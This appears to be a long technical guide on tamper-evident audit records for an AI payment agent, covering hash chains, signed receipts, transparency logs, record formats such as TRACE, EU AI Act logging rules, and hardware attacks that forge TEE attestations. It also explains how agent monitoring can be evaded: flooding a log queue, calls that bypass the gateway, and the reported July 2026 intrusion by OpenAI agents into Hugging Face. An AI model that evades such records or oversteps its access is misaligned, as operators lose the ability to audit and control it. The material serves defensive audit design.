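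A hash tree needs less data than a hash chain to prove that an event is in the log, and the difference grows with the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach compared the two on a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained one randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

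The April version of Farley's proposal puts one byte in front of the data when hashing an entry and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes. This prevents someone from presenting two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

A Merkle proof shows that a reading is in the tree, but not that another reading is absent. In the vaccine case, this helps the shipper more than the carrier. Under version 3, the shipper has to show more than 30 warm minutes, so 31 warm readings with their proofs are enough, and the proofs take up less than 11 kilobytes. To show that there were at most 30 warm minutes, the carrier would have to produce every reading.

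### Signing every reading or once an hour

The signatures in Farley's basic scheme are 64 bytes long. The recorder could sign every reading, or only the latest hash in the chain once an hour.

| | Every reading | Once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures a day | 1,440 | 24 |
| Bytes of signatures a day | 92,160 | 1,536 |
| Readings without a signature at any moment | One at most | Up to 60 |

Someone who takes over the recorder's software can change anything recorded since the last signature, and the chip will then sign the altered version. With hourly signing, the whole 42-minute warm spell could fall between two signatures. A power cut could also leave most of an hour's records unsigned.

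Ninety-two kilobytes a day is very little even for cheap memory, so this recorder should sign every reading. Hourly signatures suit a sensor that takes thousands of readings a second or has to run for years on a small battery. Such a sensor can protect the readings between signatures with Schneier and Kelsey's codes, which need much less computation.

The tree is still useful over a poor mobile connection. Every hour the recorder can send the current root, the number of readings and a signature, which together take about 100 bytes. Once the root has been received, nobody can change the readings it covers without causing a mismatch. The full file can follow when the truck arrives.

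### Receipts from an outside log

If the carrier keeps those roots, it can replace them along with the readings. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper described in a 2013 specification, solved a similar problem for the certificates that identify websites. Public logs collect the certificates in a Merkle tree and regularly sign the root. A log can also prove that an earlier tree is the beginning of the current one, which means that its operator has added entries without changing or removing any.

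*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to any kind of signed statement. The architecture, known as SCITT, became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. A transparency log checks each submission against its admission rules, adds it, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who has the log's public key can check the receipt offline. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers but does hold them accountable. The log would still issue a receipt for a misleading reading, such as a cold one from a sensor placed in a box of ice.

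A dishonest log operator could show the two companies different histories. They would discover this only by comparing the roots they received. Emirdag adds that an agent's operator and the log's operator can together invent, suppress or change records if nobody else holds evidence. The shipper therefore shouldn't run the log that covers its own agent, and both companies should store their own copies of the receipts.

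### Clocks and days without a connection

The driver may be able to set the recorder's clock back or slow it down. Sequence numbers preserve the order of the readings even if the clock is wrong, but the clause depends on how long the load was warm. If the clock ran at two-thirds of its normal speed, the recorder would take 28 readings in 42 minutes, and the carrier would owe nothing.

The warehouses at either end can detect a slow clock because it produces too few readings. A journey of exactly five days should produce 7,200. A short slowdown is harder to detect, so the chip that signs the readings should also contain the timer.

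Two outside signals can limit the range of times when a reading could have been made. A receipt shows that the reading existed by the time the log received it. If the recorder includes a fresh random number from an outside server in its next reading, that reading can't be older than the number. With a good connection, the two limits may be seconds apart. If the truck is out of range for three days, they are three days apart, and the auditor has only the recorder's own clock to date readings within that period. This hardly matters for the September load, because the warehouse provides the collection date and the recorder only has to measure the 42 minutes.

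Emirdag's admission rules would cause trouble for devices that go offline, because the log must reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after capture. If a truck terminal unlocked the doors while out of range and didn't reconnect within that time, it could never register the action. For such devices, accepting late records and giving each one a receipt showing when it arrived would be better, so that an auditor can see the delay and ask about it.

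### Records that someone deleted or never made

Like the clause register, the chain doesn't reveal when records are missing from its end. If the truck warmed up during the last hour of the journey, the driver could delete every record from then on without invalidating any earlier signature.

Farley argues that leaving out the newest records is the omission most worth guarding against, since the newest record is often the one an operator wants to hide. A signed statement of the number of records and the last hash guards against this if it is kept where the operator can't delete it. The recorder's hourly message provides such a statement for all records up to the latest message. The receiving warehouse can cover any later records by reading the final number when it unloads the truck. An auditor who has no outside count can report that the records are intact, but under Farley's rules must not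 report that they are complete.

No later check can recover an event that nobody recorded. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an essay by the developer of the coding-agent recorder AgentTrace, explains how this happens. The tool may start after the session begins, a program that the agent launches may run where the tool can't observe it, or a network request may bypass the recording component. Even then, the hash chain over the captured events would still be valid.

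The essay proposes labelling each fact by how the tool obtained it. "Test suite passed", for example, could mean that the tool recorded the test program's result, or only that it found those words in the agent's summary. For the vaccine claim, "collection date from the warehouse's system" and "collection date from the delivery note" should be separate entries.

Emirdag suggests that a gap in the sequence numbers will reveal suppressed records even when an attacker controls the software that captures them. That holds only if the attacker removes a record after it has a number, because discarding the event earlier leaves no gap.

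A logging system can also lose records by design. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires that logging never delay a decision. Events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. When the queue is full, the software drops the oldest event for each new one and keeps a count of how many it has dropped. An attacker could try to hide an action by following it with enough harmless ones to push its record out of the queue.

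For the vaccine payment, the gate should write its record, wait for the log's receipt, and only then send the order to the bank, because a complete log matters more than a prompt payment. The relay that disconnects a faulty power line can't wait for a receipt, so it needs enough local storage to hold its records through the longest likely outage.

Microsoft's draft also shows why an auditor has to know which fields a hash covers. Version 1.0 has fields for the policy version, the hash of the action's arguments and the person who approved the action, but the entry's hash covers none of them. Someone could change the policy version from 3 to 4 in a stored entry, and the entry would still pass the check. Microsoft discloses this and plans for the hash to cover those fields in version 1.1. Until then, operators can put the clause version in the general data field, which the hash covers.

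### Signing at the wrong point

In September 2025, Adam Horshack, a photographer, showed how to make a Nikon Z6III camera put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon had added a feature to the camera that signs photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for showing where an image came from. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines a new exposure with an image already on the memory card. Horshack supplied an image from elsewhere, and the camera combined it with a new exposure and signed the result.

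The camera signed the file at the end of its processing, when the file could already contain material that had never passed through the lens. Nobody had to steal the key or break the cryptography to get such a file signed. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost the assurance it was meant to give.

A temperature recorder has similar weak points between the sensor and the file. It might let a technician restore old readings from a card after a battery change. It might also correct for a sensor that reads too high, or generate artificial readings in a test mode. If the chip signs whatever the software sends it, someone could use any of these features to get a false reading signed.

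Readings should therefore be signed as early as possible, ideally by a chip in the same sealed housing as the sensor. The chip should sign the raw value, and the software can store a correction beside it as a separate entry. Readings from any other source should get a different label or no signature. Before buying the recorder, the shipper should try every import, test and repair function to see whether any of them produces a signed reading.

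### What a record of an agent's action should contain

The record of the vaccine payment has to let a stranger reconstruct the decision without the shipper's help. It should identify the program, model and prompt by their hashes and refer to the attestation that covers them. It also needs the hashes of the temperature file, the clause's version record and the register, along with the collection date and its source. It should include the agent's proposal, the gate's answer and the reason for it, and the exact payment order. A sequence number, the previous record's hash and the time fix its place in the log. Refusals need records too, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the gate ever stopped anything.

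A hash is useful only if the auditor can compute it independently. Farley points out that if only the operator knows how it derived a "policy hash", the auditor has to trust the operator about which policy applied. The operator should publish the exact files and the method, or at least give them to the other party. It also has to keep the original files, because nobody can recover the temperature readings from their hash.

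Hashing doesn't hide short or predictable values such as account numbers, because anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. Farley's format therefore has an option to add a random value, called a salt, to each field before hashing it. Emirdag's format lets an operator remove private data and keep a hash of the original, but doesn't require a salt.

The gate's approval and the bank's payment need separate records, because the bank may reject an order after the gate approves it, or the connection may fail. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows that an action was permitted, not that it was carried out, and says that confusing the two is a common error. The bank's confirmation should become a second record with the same claim number.

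### TRACE

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed common format for such records. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, introduced version 0.1 in June 2026. PyPI's *TRACE* page, on the main index of Python packages, presents it as a developer preview that may change before version 1.0. It combines existing standards in one signed token, the EAT described earlier. The page includes this sample record for a payments agent:

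| Field | What it contains | What an auditor should bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | The version of the format | Later versions may differ |
| `iat` | The time of issue | It depends on the issuer's clock |
| `subject` | The agent's SPIFFE name | The name is only as reliable as the entry registered for it |
| `model` | The model's provider, name, version and a hash of its weights | Only someone who has the weights can check the hash |
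| `runtime` | The type of TEE, its measurement and a link to the chip maker's data | The sample does not include the chip's signed report |
| `policy` | A hash of the rules, their version and whether the system enforces them | The rules may be wrong or may not apply to this case |
| `data_class` | A label such as "confidential" | The label does not identify the data |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the tool calls and their number | The auditor needs the transcript itself |
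| `build_provenance` | Who built the program, its hash and a security rating for the build process | A sound build process can still build bad code |
| `appraisal` | A verifier's verdict on the attestation | The auditor has to trust that verifier or repeat the check |
| `transparency` | A link to an entry in a public log | The auditor has to fetch the entry and compare it |
| `cnf` | The agent's public key | The attestation has to cover the same key |

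The sample would raise questions in an audit. Its issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, but its link to the log is dated 23 June 2026. It also gives a hash of Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights, which an outside auditor could not check because Anthropic doesn't release them. These are probably mistakes in an illustration, but a program that checked only the signature would miss both.

For the vaccine claim, the format lacks separate fields for the temperature file, the collection date and the result. They could go in the tool transcript if the shipper keeps it and shows it to the carrier. Version 0.1 supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's H100 and, on request, OPAQUE's own platform, so the agent on the server could produce a TRACE record but the recorder in the truck could not.

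*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) sets out further limits in its description of cMCP, the software that produces TRACE records. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer. cMCP checks an agent's tool calls inside a TEE and records which tools the agent called, which policy was loaded and the policy decision on each call. The record doesn't yet cover what happens inside the tool's server, so the warehouse's system could return a false date without affecting the record.

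cMCP issues one signed record per session unless operators configure it to issue one per call. The default makes no difference to the vaccine agent, which starts a new virtual machine for each claim, but it would for an agent that handled hundreds of claims in a session. In July the developers were still working on entering each record in a public log. Siddique also states that the attestation doesn't show that the policy is the right one, and that the design assumes an attacker doesn't have the physical machine.

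On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE and govern it independently of any one vendor. The foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute as the developers, and reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. The download count is weak evidence of use, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

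The format's governance is unfinished. The announcement assigned the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. Siddique acknowledges a longer-term risk that a format can drift towards the needs of the company that uses it most. The plan is to keep the format open while companies charge for vouching for the records, and Siddique accepts that this could again concentrate trust in a few companies.

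OPAQUE cites the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face as evidence that written policies and sandbox settings don't show what an agent did. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what agents "actually did", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Siddique's description is narrower and more accurate, because a TRACE record covers only the calls that pass through the gateway and would miss any that an agent made by another route.

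### Drafts for receipts, logs and conversations

The IETF has received three competing formats. Farley's covers single decisions, and Emirdag's covers completed actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers a whole session. All three are only drafts, while the SCITT architecture for logs is a proposed standard.

| | Farley | Emirdag | Birkholz and colleagues |
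|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | A decision to allow or refuse an action | An action with outside effects, such as a payment | A session, with its messages, tool calls and reasoning |
| Prompts and arguments | Left out, with an optional hash | Hashes and optional summaries | Included |
| Order of records | Optional hash chain | Compulsory hash chain and sequence numbers | Links between the entries in a session |
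| Outside log | Left to the operator | Required, under independent control | Supported |
| Latest version | 29 August 2026 | April 2026, expired 15 October | 31 August 2026 |

A full conversation is the most useful record for finding out why an agent made a mistake, but it also contains the most private data. Birkholz and colleagues note that the agent's visible reasoning, as recorded there, may differ from the process that produced its actions, and a signature on the text can't show whether it does.

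For the vaccine payment, the gate's decision and the bank's confirmation belong in an outside log. The shipper can keep the agent's conversation private and put only a salted hash of it in the log. In a dispute, the carrier can ask for the conversation and check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. Emirdag's format fits the payment itself quite well, although it oddly requires every payment record to include at least one redacted field.

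Other drafts cover narrower needs. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties a permission to the exact bytes of the request before the agent sends it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires a hash chain but makes signatures optional. Without a signature or an outside receipt, an administrator could recompute the whole chain. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) is the most explicit about its limits. It does not claim that the agent was correct, that the agent's inputs were true or complete, or that anything happened in the outside world as a result.

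### Auditing the vaccine payment

Suppose the carrier has paid the €400,000 and asks an independent auditor to check the payment six months later. The auditor should request each item from the party with the least reason to falsify it:

- from the manufacturer, the recorder's certificate, and from the independent reviewer, the approved measurement;
- from the outside log, all entries for the agent and the gate during that period, and the current signed root;
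- from the warehouses, the times of collection and delivery and the recorder's final sequence number;
- from the carrier, the full temperature file, and from the shipper, the attestation reports and the agent's records;
- from both companies, the clause register and their own copies of the log's receipts;
- from the bank, its confirmation of the payment.

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on the ones before it. For example, counting the warm minutes in a file is useless if the gate may have read a different file.

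| Step | Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public keys match copies from outside the records | The auditor can't tell who signed anything |
| 2 | The signatures on the agent's and gate's records are valid | Someone altered a record or used another key |
| 3 | The log contains the records, and its root agrees with both companies' receipts | Someone added a record late, or the log has shown different histories |
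| 4 | The sequence numbers have no gaps and reach the number known outside | Records are missing |
| 5 | The attestations cover the approved programs and the keys that signed the records | Another program may have made the decision |
| 6 | The temperature file matches the hash in the gate's record, and the recorder's signatures are valid | The auditor has a different file from the one the gate used, or someone altered the readings |
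| 7 | The number of readings fits the length of the journey | Readings are missing, or the clock ran wrong |
| 8 | The warehouse's collection date is 29 September | The gate may have used the wrong date |
| 9 | The register gives version 3 for that date | The gate applied the wrong clause |
| 10 | The file contains more than 30 warm minutes | The carrier did not owe the money |
| 11 | The bank made one payment that matches the order | The bank paid nothing, paid twice or paid a different amount |

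The first step is easy to skip because many records contain their own public key. Farley forbids verifiers to rely on that key, since a forger can sign a false record with a new key and include the matching public key, and the record would then pass the check every time.

A failure in any of steps 1 to 7 means that the auditor can't rely on part of the evidence and has to look for other sources, such as a second recorder or the warehouse's own measurements on arrival. It doesn't show that the carrier was overcharged. The response should also fit the failure, since a 40-minute gap on a hot afternoon matters more than one missed reading during a battery change.

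Failures in steps 8 to 10 are more serious for the payment. The records may be genuine and show that the gate made a mistake. The carrier would then have a claim for repayment, and the signed records would be its best evidence.

The two companies should rehearse the audit before the first real claim. They can give the auditor a test file with one reading removed from the end, one altered collection date and one record signed with an unknown key, and see whether the auditor finds all three.

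### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help its provider to monitor it after it goes on sale, and help the organisations using it to monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

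Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or outside logs. Emirdag summarises it as "tamper-resistant logging", which goes further than the text. An ordinary log file could satisfy the article, and signing a log wouldn't make it compliant if it left out the relevant events.

A claim between two companies over spoiled vaccines is probably not high-risk under the Act. An agent could be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in an electricity grid, assesses people's creditworthiness, or prices their life or health insurance.

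The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Article 12 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the high-risk rules, including Article 12, in a deal on the separate AI proposal in the Digital Omnibus, the package of changes to EU digital law. Under the deal, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

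Providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least twelve months, to satisfy the rules in other fields as well. Either period could be too short for a commercial contract. The shipper and the carrier should keep their records, the original files and the old public keys for as long as either can still bring a claim.

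## Preparing for broken hardware

An auditor who accepts the attestation reports behind the vaccine payment relies on the chips that signed them. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs in Intel's and AMD's server processors, including fully patched ones. Operators therefore need to work out in advance how much damage a broken chip could do and how they will respond when someone announces the next attack.

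### Eight attacks since September 2025

Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop require physical access, because the attacker has to put a small circuit board (an interposer) between the processor and a memory module. Someone who controls the server's software can carry out the other four attacks in the table without opening the machine, although Mior also requires the machine to have a device such as a graphics card. DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

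| Attack | Published | Platforms | Access | Equipment | Loss | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Physical | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity on SGX; attestation on SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | Intel SGX (DDR4) | Physical, under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of a signing key, and so attestation | Intel: out of scope |
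| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Physical, 3–15 minutes by different accounts, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy; attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host, with hyperthreading on | None | Integrity, and through it secret keys | Updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | None | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware updates |
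| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | One brief physical visit, and control of the host | $159 in parts | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on TDX; less on SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A graphics card or similar device | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Firmware in August, more due in December |
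| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | None | Secrecy | Microcode in August, more due in November |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the WireTap team used a stolen signing key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX. The team then received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves. The TEE.fail team signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek adds that keys stolen this way can also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Battering RAM is cheaper but works only on the older memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, it let attackers read and change anything in an SGX enclave.

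DDRop brought this kind of active interference to DDR5. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones only read data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started a rogue virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware then issued a valid report for it.

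The software attacks are just as serious. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that a malicious host could get past a confidential virtual machine's password check and recover one of its private keys. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, which opens its memory to the host. The switch took 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the victim couldn't detect it. The Mior attack achieved much the same result in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

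The evidence for Skyfall is a little weaker. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but only after changing the victim's operating system to pause while the key was exposed. A real attacker would need another technique to stop the machine at that moment, and the researchers say one exists.

All four software attacks target AMD. *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP* describes Staleus, a relative of Fabricked that also targets AMD. Part of the difference between the companies may come from what researchers can examine, so it may be a weaker reason to choose Intel than it looks. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both companies but gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, while AMD publishes documentation and some source code. In an earlier review, Google looked for weaknesses of this kind in TDX and found none, though it also complained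 about the missing documentation. I would still choose TDX for the vaccine agent, but with less confidence than I would have from the table alone.

### Why the protections failed

When server processors encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the traffic to memory can't decrypt it directly, but can learn which encrypted values correspond to which data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method behind WireTap and TEE.fail as building a dictionary that maps encrypted values to data. This works for data with few possible values, such as the data used in some steps of computing a signature.

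DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write, the old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. The first version of SGX checked freshness using a tree of hashes, like the Merkle trees in the previous section, but it had only about 128 megabytes to protect. Later designs protect hundreds of gigabytes, and updating the tree on every write would slow the server badly, so the designers left the check out.

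Fabricked and Mior have a different cause. When a server starts, its BIOS sets up the routes between the processor, the memory and the attached devices. The cloud operator can replace the BIOS, so AMD doesn't trust it and has a separate security processor check the result. Schlüter and colleagues found that this processor never checked whether the BIOS had locked the routes. A malicious BIOS could leave them open and divert the security processor's writes. The table protecting each page of memory was then never properly filled in, but the system still reported a successful start.

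AMD's fix for Fabricked doesn't cover Mior, which reaches the same table through a separate flaw. A patch closes one route but doesn't change the basic design, in which an untrusted program does the setup for a trusted one.

StackWarp and Skyfall exploit features that make the processor faster. With hyperthreading, two programs share one processor core, and StackWarp lets the host disturb a protected program from the other half of the core. Skyfall reads data that the processor leaves in its cache after a virtual machine fails to start.

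### What an attacker gains against an agent

A stolen attestation key lets unprotected code pass as protected. The shipper's administrator only rents a virtual machine, so he can't put an interposer in the cloud company's server or replace its BIOS. He can, however, buy a used server, extract its key at home, and run a doctored agent on an ordinary computer. The agent uses the stolen key to sign reports that contain the approved measurement and the carrier's nonce, and the carrier's key service sends it the payment credential. If the verifier accepts every genuine chip, a key extracted from any one of them is enough.

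Stale memory could bring back an old clause or balance. Suppose the gate records that it has paid €300,000 of a €400,000 daily limit, and the attacker drops that write. The gate still finds a total of zero and approves another €400,000. A program might also load version 4 of the clause into memory that still contains version 3. The remedies for rolled-back files wouldn't help, since the file on the disk would be current. These examples extrapolate from DDRop, which dropped writes to the tables that control a virtual machine's memory. Picking out a single balance would probably be harder.

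An attacker who can change memory directly can change the decision. Suppose the gate checks the signature on the temperature file and counts 42 warm minutes, but the attacker changes the 42 to 28 before the comparison. The signed record would then contain the correct hash of the file and the wrong result. An auditor who recounted the readings would notice, but the shipper would go unpaid in the meantime.

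In the vaccine case, a loss of secrecy matters mainly because it can expose the keys. If the host reads the gate's signing key from memory, it can sign payment orders on any computer, and the bank can't distinguish them from the gate's.

### Are physical attacks a fair test?

Intel and AMD both place interposers outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail on those grounds. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail as on the two earlier DDR4 attacks. A patch would be difficult anyway, because microcode can't replace the memory encryption built into a chip. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

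AMD treats software attacks differently and issued updates for all four in the table. Side channels are an exception. AMD's *TDXRay* concerns a tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD considers such techniques known and out of scope for its own chips, and leaves it to software developers to write code whose memory use reveals nothing.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise argue that customers buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machine. They write that an interposer could get into a server through a technician with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, or a government order.

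The Ritual engineer takes a middle position. A large data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an interposer attack there would involve several people who might talk. But the essay points out that the keys are then protected only by this physical security, and an attacker who gets past it needs just $1,000 to obtain them. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

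I think the vendors' position is defensible as a description of what they sell, and a buyer should read it that way. Neither company offers protection from someone who can open the server. A blockchain that lets strangers run its servers at home needs that protection, but the shipper and the carrier can do without it if they know where the server is.

The disclosures describe attacks carried out in laboratories and on test networks, rather than thefts from working systems. TEE.fail, for example, used a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a system for assembling blockchain transactions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of a real attack might never find out. After a DDRop attack, the host can put the original data back and leave the virtual machine running with its attestation unchanged.

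### Accepting only known machines

The best defence against a stolen attestation key is to stop accepting every genuine chip. A normal attestation shows that a chip is real, but not where it is. The essay gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Several methods add the missing information:

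| Method | Who vouches for the location | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro attestation | Amazon | No encrypted memory, and Amazon stays in the trusted computing base |
| Azure's certificate for each virtual machine | Microsoft | The chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which then measures the customer's |
| Google's Confidential Space | Google | Runs only containers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Whoever operates the server | Intel had not released the tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent |
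| Proof of Cloud | People who inspect the hardware | They have to check one processor at a time, and the public register could not yet be searched |

The customer can also keep a list of processors that the cloud company has confirmed as its own. Every TDX report identifies the processor that produced it, so the carrier can reject reports from processors that aren't on the list, including those signed with a key from a used server. The list takes work to maintain because the vaccine agent starts a new virtual machine for each claim, and the cloud company may put it on a different server every time. The shipper would have to pay for a reserved server or keep asking for new entries.

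After WireTap and TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so, even though these networks had the strongest reasons to rely on attestation alone.

Knowing the location doesn't protect against the cloud company's own staff, but it reduces the possible attackers from anyone with a used server to a few people whom the company can identify and who have little interest in a vaccine claim.

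### Patches, keys and a second signature

Requiring a minimum patch level protects against known software attacks. Fabricked and Mior forge the measurement in a report, but the chip's certificate should still reveal the old firmware. For StackWarp, the verifier can also require that the server has hyperthreading switched off, a setting included in AMD's attestation report. *StackWarp* in effect recommends this, arguing that leaving hyperthreading on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity. Switching it off slows the server somewhat, so it makes more sense for the small gate than for a large language model.

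Patches often arrive late. AMD dated its security firmware for Mior 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. A verifier that requires a patch the cloud company hasn't installed will stop all payments. Customers are also usually the last to learn of a flaw. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public heard in April 2026. They note that cloud companies have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so they can install the patch, although in this threat model the cloud company may be the attacker.

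Replacing keys limits how long a thief can use one. The gate's signing key is easy to replace because the program can create a new one for each claim, though the bank then has to register each new public key. The chip's attestation key is harder to replace. With Intel's endorsement scheme, a factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so endorsements of the old identity no longer apply and reports forged under it fail. But the reset doesn't change the server's memory encryption, and someone who still has access to the server could steal the new key in under an hour. Replacing the key therefore does little good until the operator finds out how the thief got in.

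For large payments, the bank can require signatures from two gates on different vendors' hardware, such as TDX in one company's data centre and SEV-SNP in another's. As the essay explains, this helps with integrity but not secrecy. When both machines run the same check, one honest machine is enough to expose a wrong result, but breaking either machine reveals any secret they share. The gates therefore need separate keys, and each should fetch the readings, the collection date and the clause register itself.

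DDRop affects both vendors, so using two kinds of chip in the same building would add little protection against a dishonest technician. Both gates also run the same rule, so if the rule wrongly allows a payment, both will sign it. Requiring both signatures makes wrongful payments harder but missed payments more common. If each gate is down 1% of the time, payments will be blocked about 2% of the time.

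A human approver costs less to set up and doesn't depend on a server's TEE. The approver should see the payment on a separate device, with the collection date taken directly from the warehouse and the warm minutes directly from the recorder. Otherwise a compromised gate could display false details.

Limiting what each key can pay caps the loss if the other protections fail. Suppose the carrier has 20 open claims of €400,000 each. If one key can pay them all, a thief who steals it can take €8 million. Giving each claim its own key limits the loss to €400,000 per stolen key. The interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, so their price won't deter a thief in either case.

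The operator should also rehearse its response to an attack becoming public. The bank should block the gate's key first, since the money leaves through the bank. The carrier then stops the key service from releasing credentials to the affected type of chip, removes those machines from its list, and starts the gate on the other vendor's hardware. I expect rehearsals will often show that nobody has the bank's number for blocking a key on a Sunday and that nobody has approved the spare gate's measurement.

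### Settings for the €400,000 payment

The amounts and periods below are suggestions, which the two companies could adjust to the number and size of their claims.

| Precaution | For the vaccine payment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known machines | The key service accepts only processors that a named cloud company has confirmed | A reserved server, or regular updates to the list |
| Patch level | The gate needs every available security update within 14 days; after that a person decides claims | Delayed payments when the cloud company is slow |
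| Keys | A new signing key for each claim, valid for one week | More work for the bank |
| Second gate | Above €50,000, the bank requires signatures from gates on Intel and AMD hardware at different companies | Twice the running cost, and more stoppages |
| Second approver | If one gate is unavailable, a person at the carrier can approve instead | Perhaps a day's delay |
| Limit per key | One payment of €400,000 to the shipper's account | None beyond the new keys |
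| Rehearsal | Every three months, with a test key and the real bank | Half a day for a few people |

If the companies adopt only one of these measures, it should be the list of known machines, because it prevents the only attack that the shipper's administrator could carry out alone. The second gate is the next priority. It would be excessive for a €2,000 claim, but the cost of running a small program twice is trivial for a €400,000 claim.

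The carrier stands to save money if a claim isn't paid, so the shipper might reasonably object to letting someone at the carrier hold up a payment. The contract can address this with a deadline, after which the claim goes to an independent third person. Delay does less harm here than a wrong payment, which the carrier might have to recover in court.

### Records signed before anyone knew of the break

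Suppose the gate ran on an AMD server and approved the vaccine payment in October 2026. Mior became public in November, and the auditor reads the record the following April. The auditor shouldn't accept the record merely because it predates the announcement, since the flaw was already in the chip and someone else may have found it earlier.

A thief could have stolen a key after October and used it to backdate a record to that month. The auditor can rule this out with a receipt that an outside log issued in October, since the record must have existed by then. The receipt does not show whether someone had already compromised the server in October, because the log would have accepted a false record like any other.

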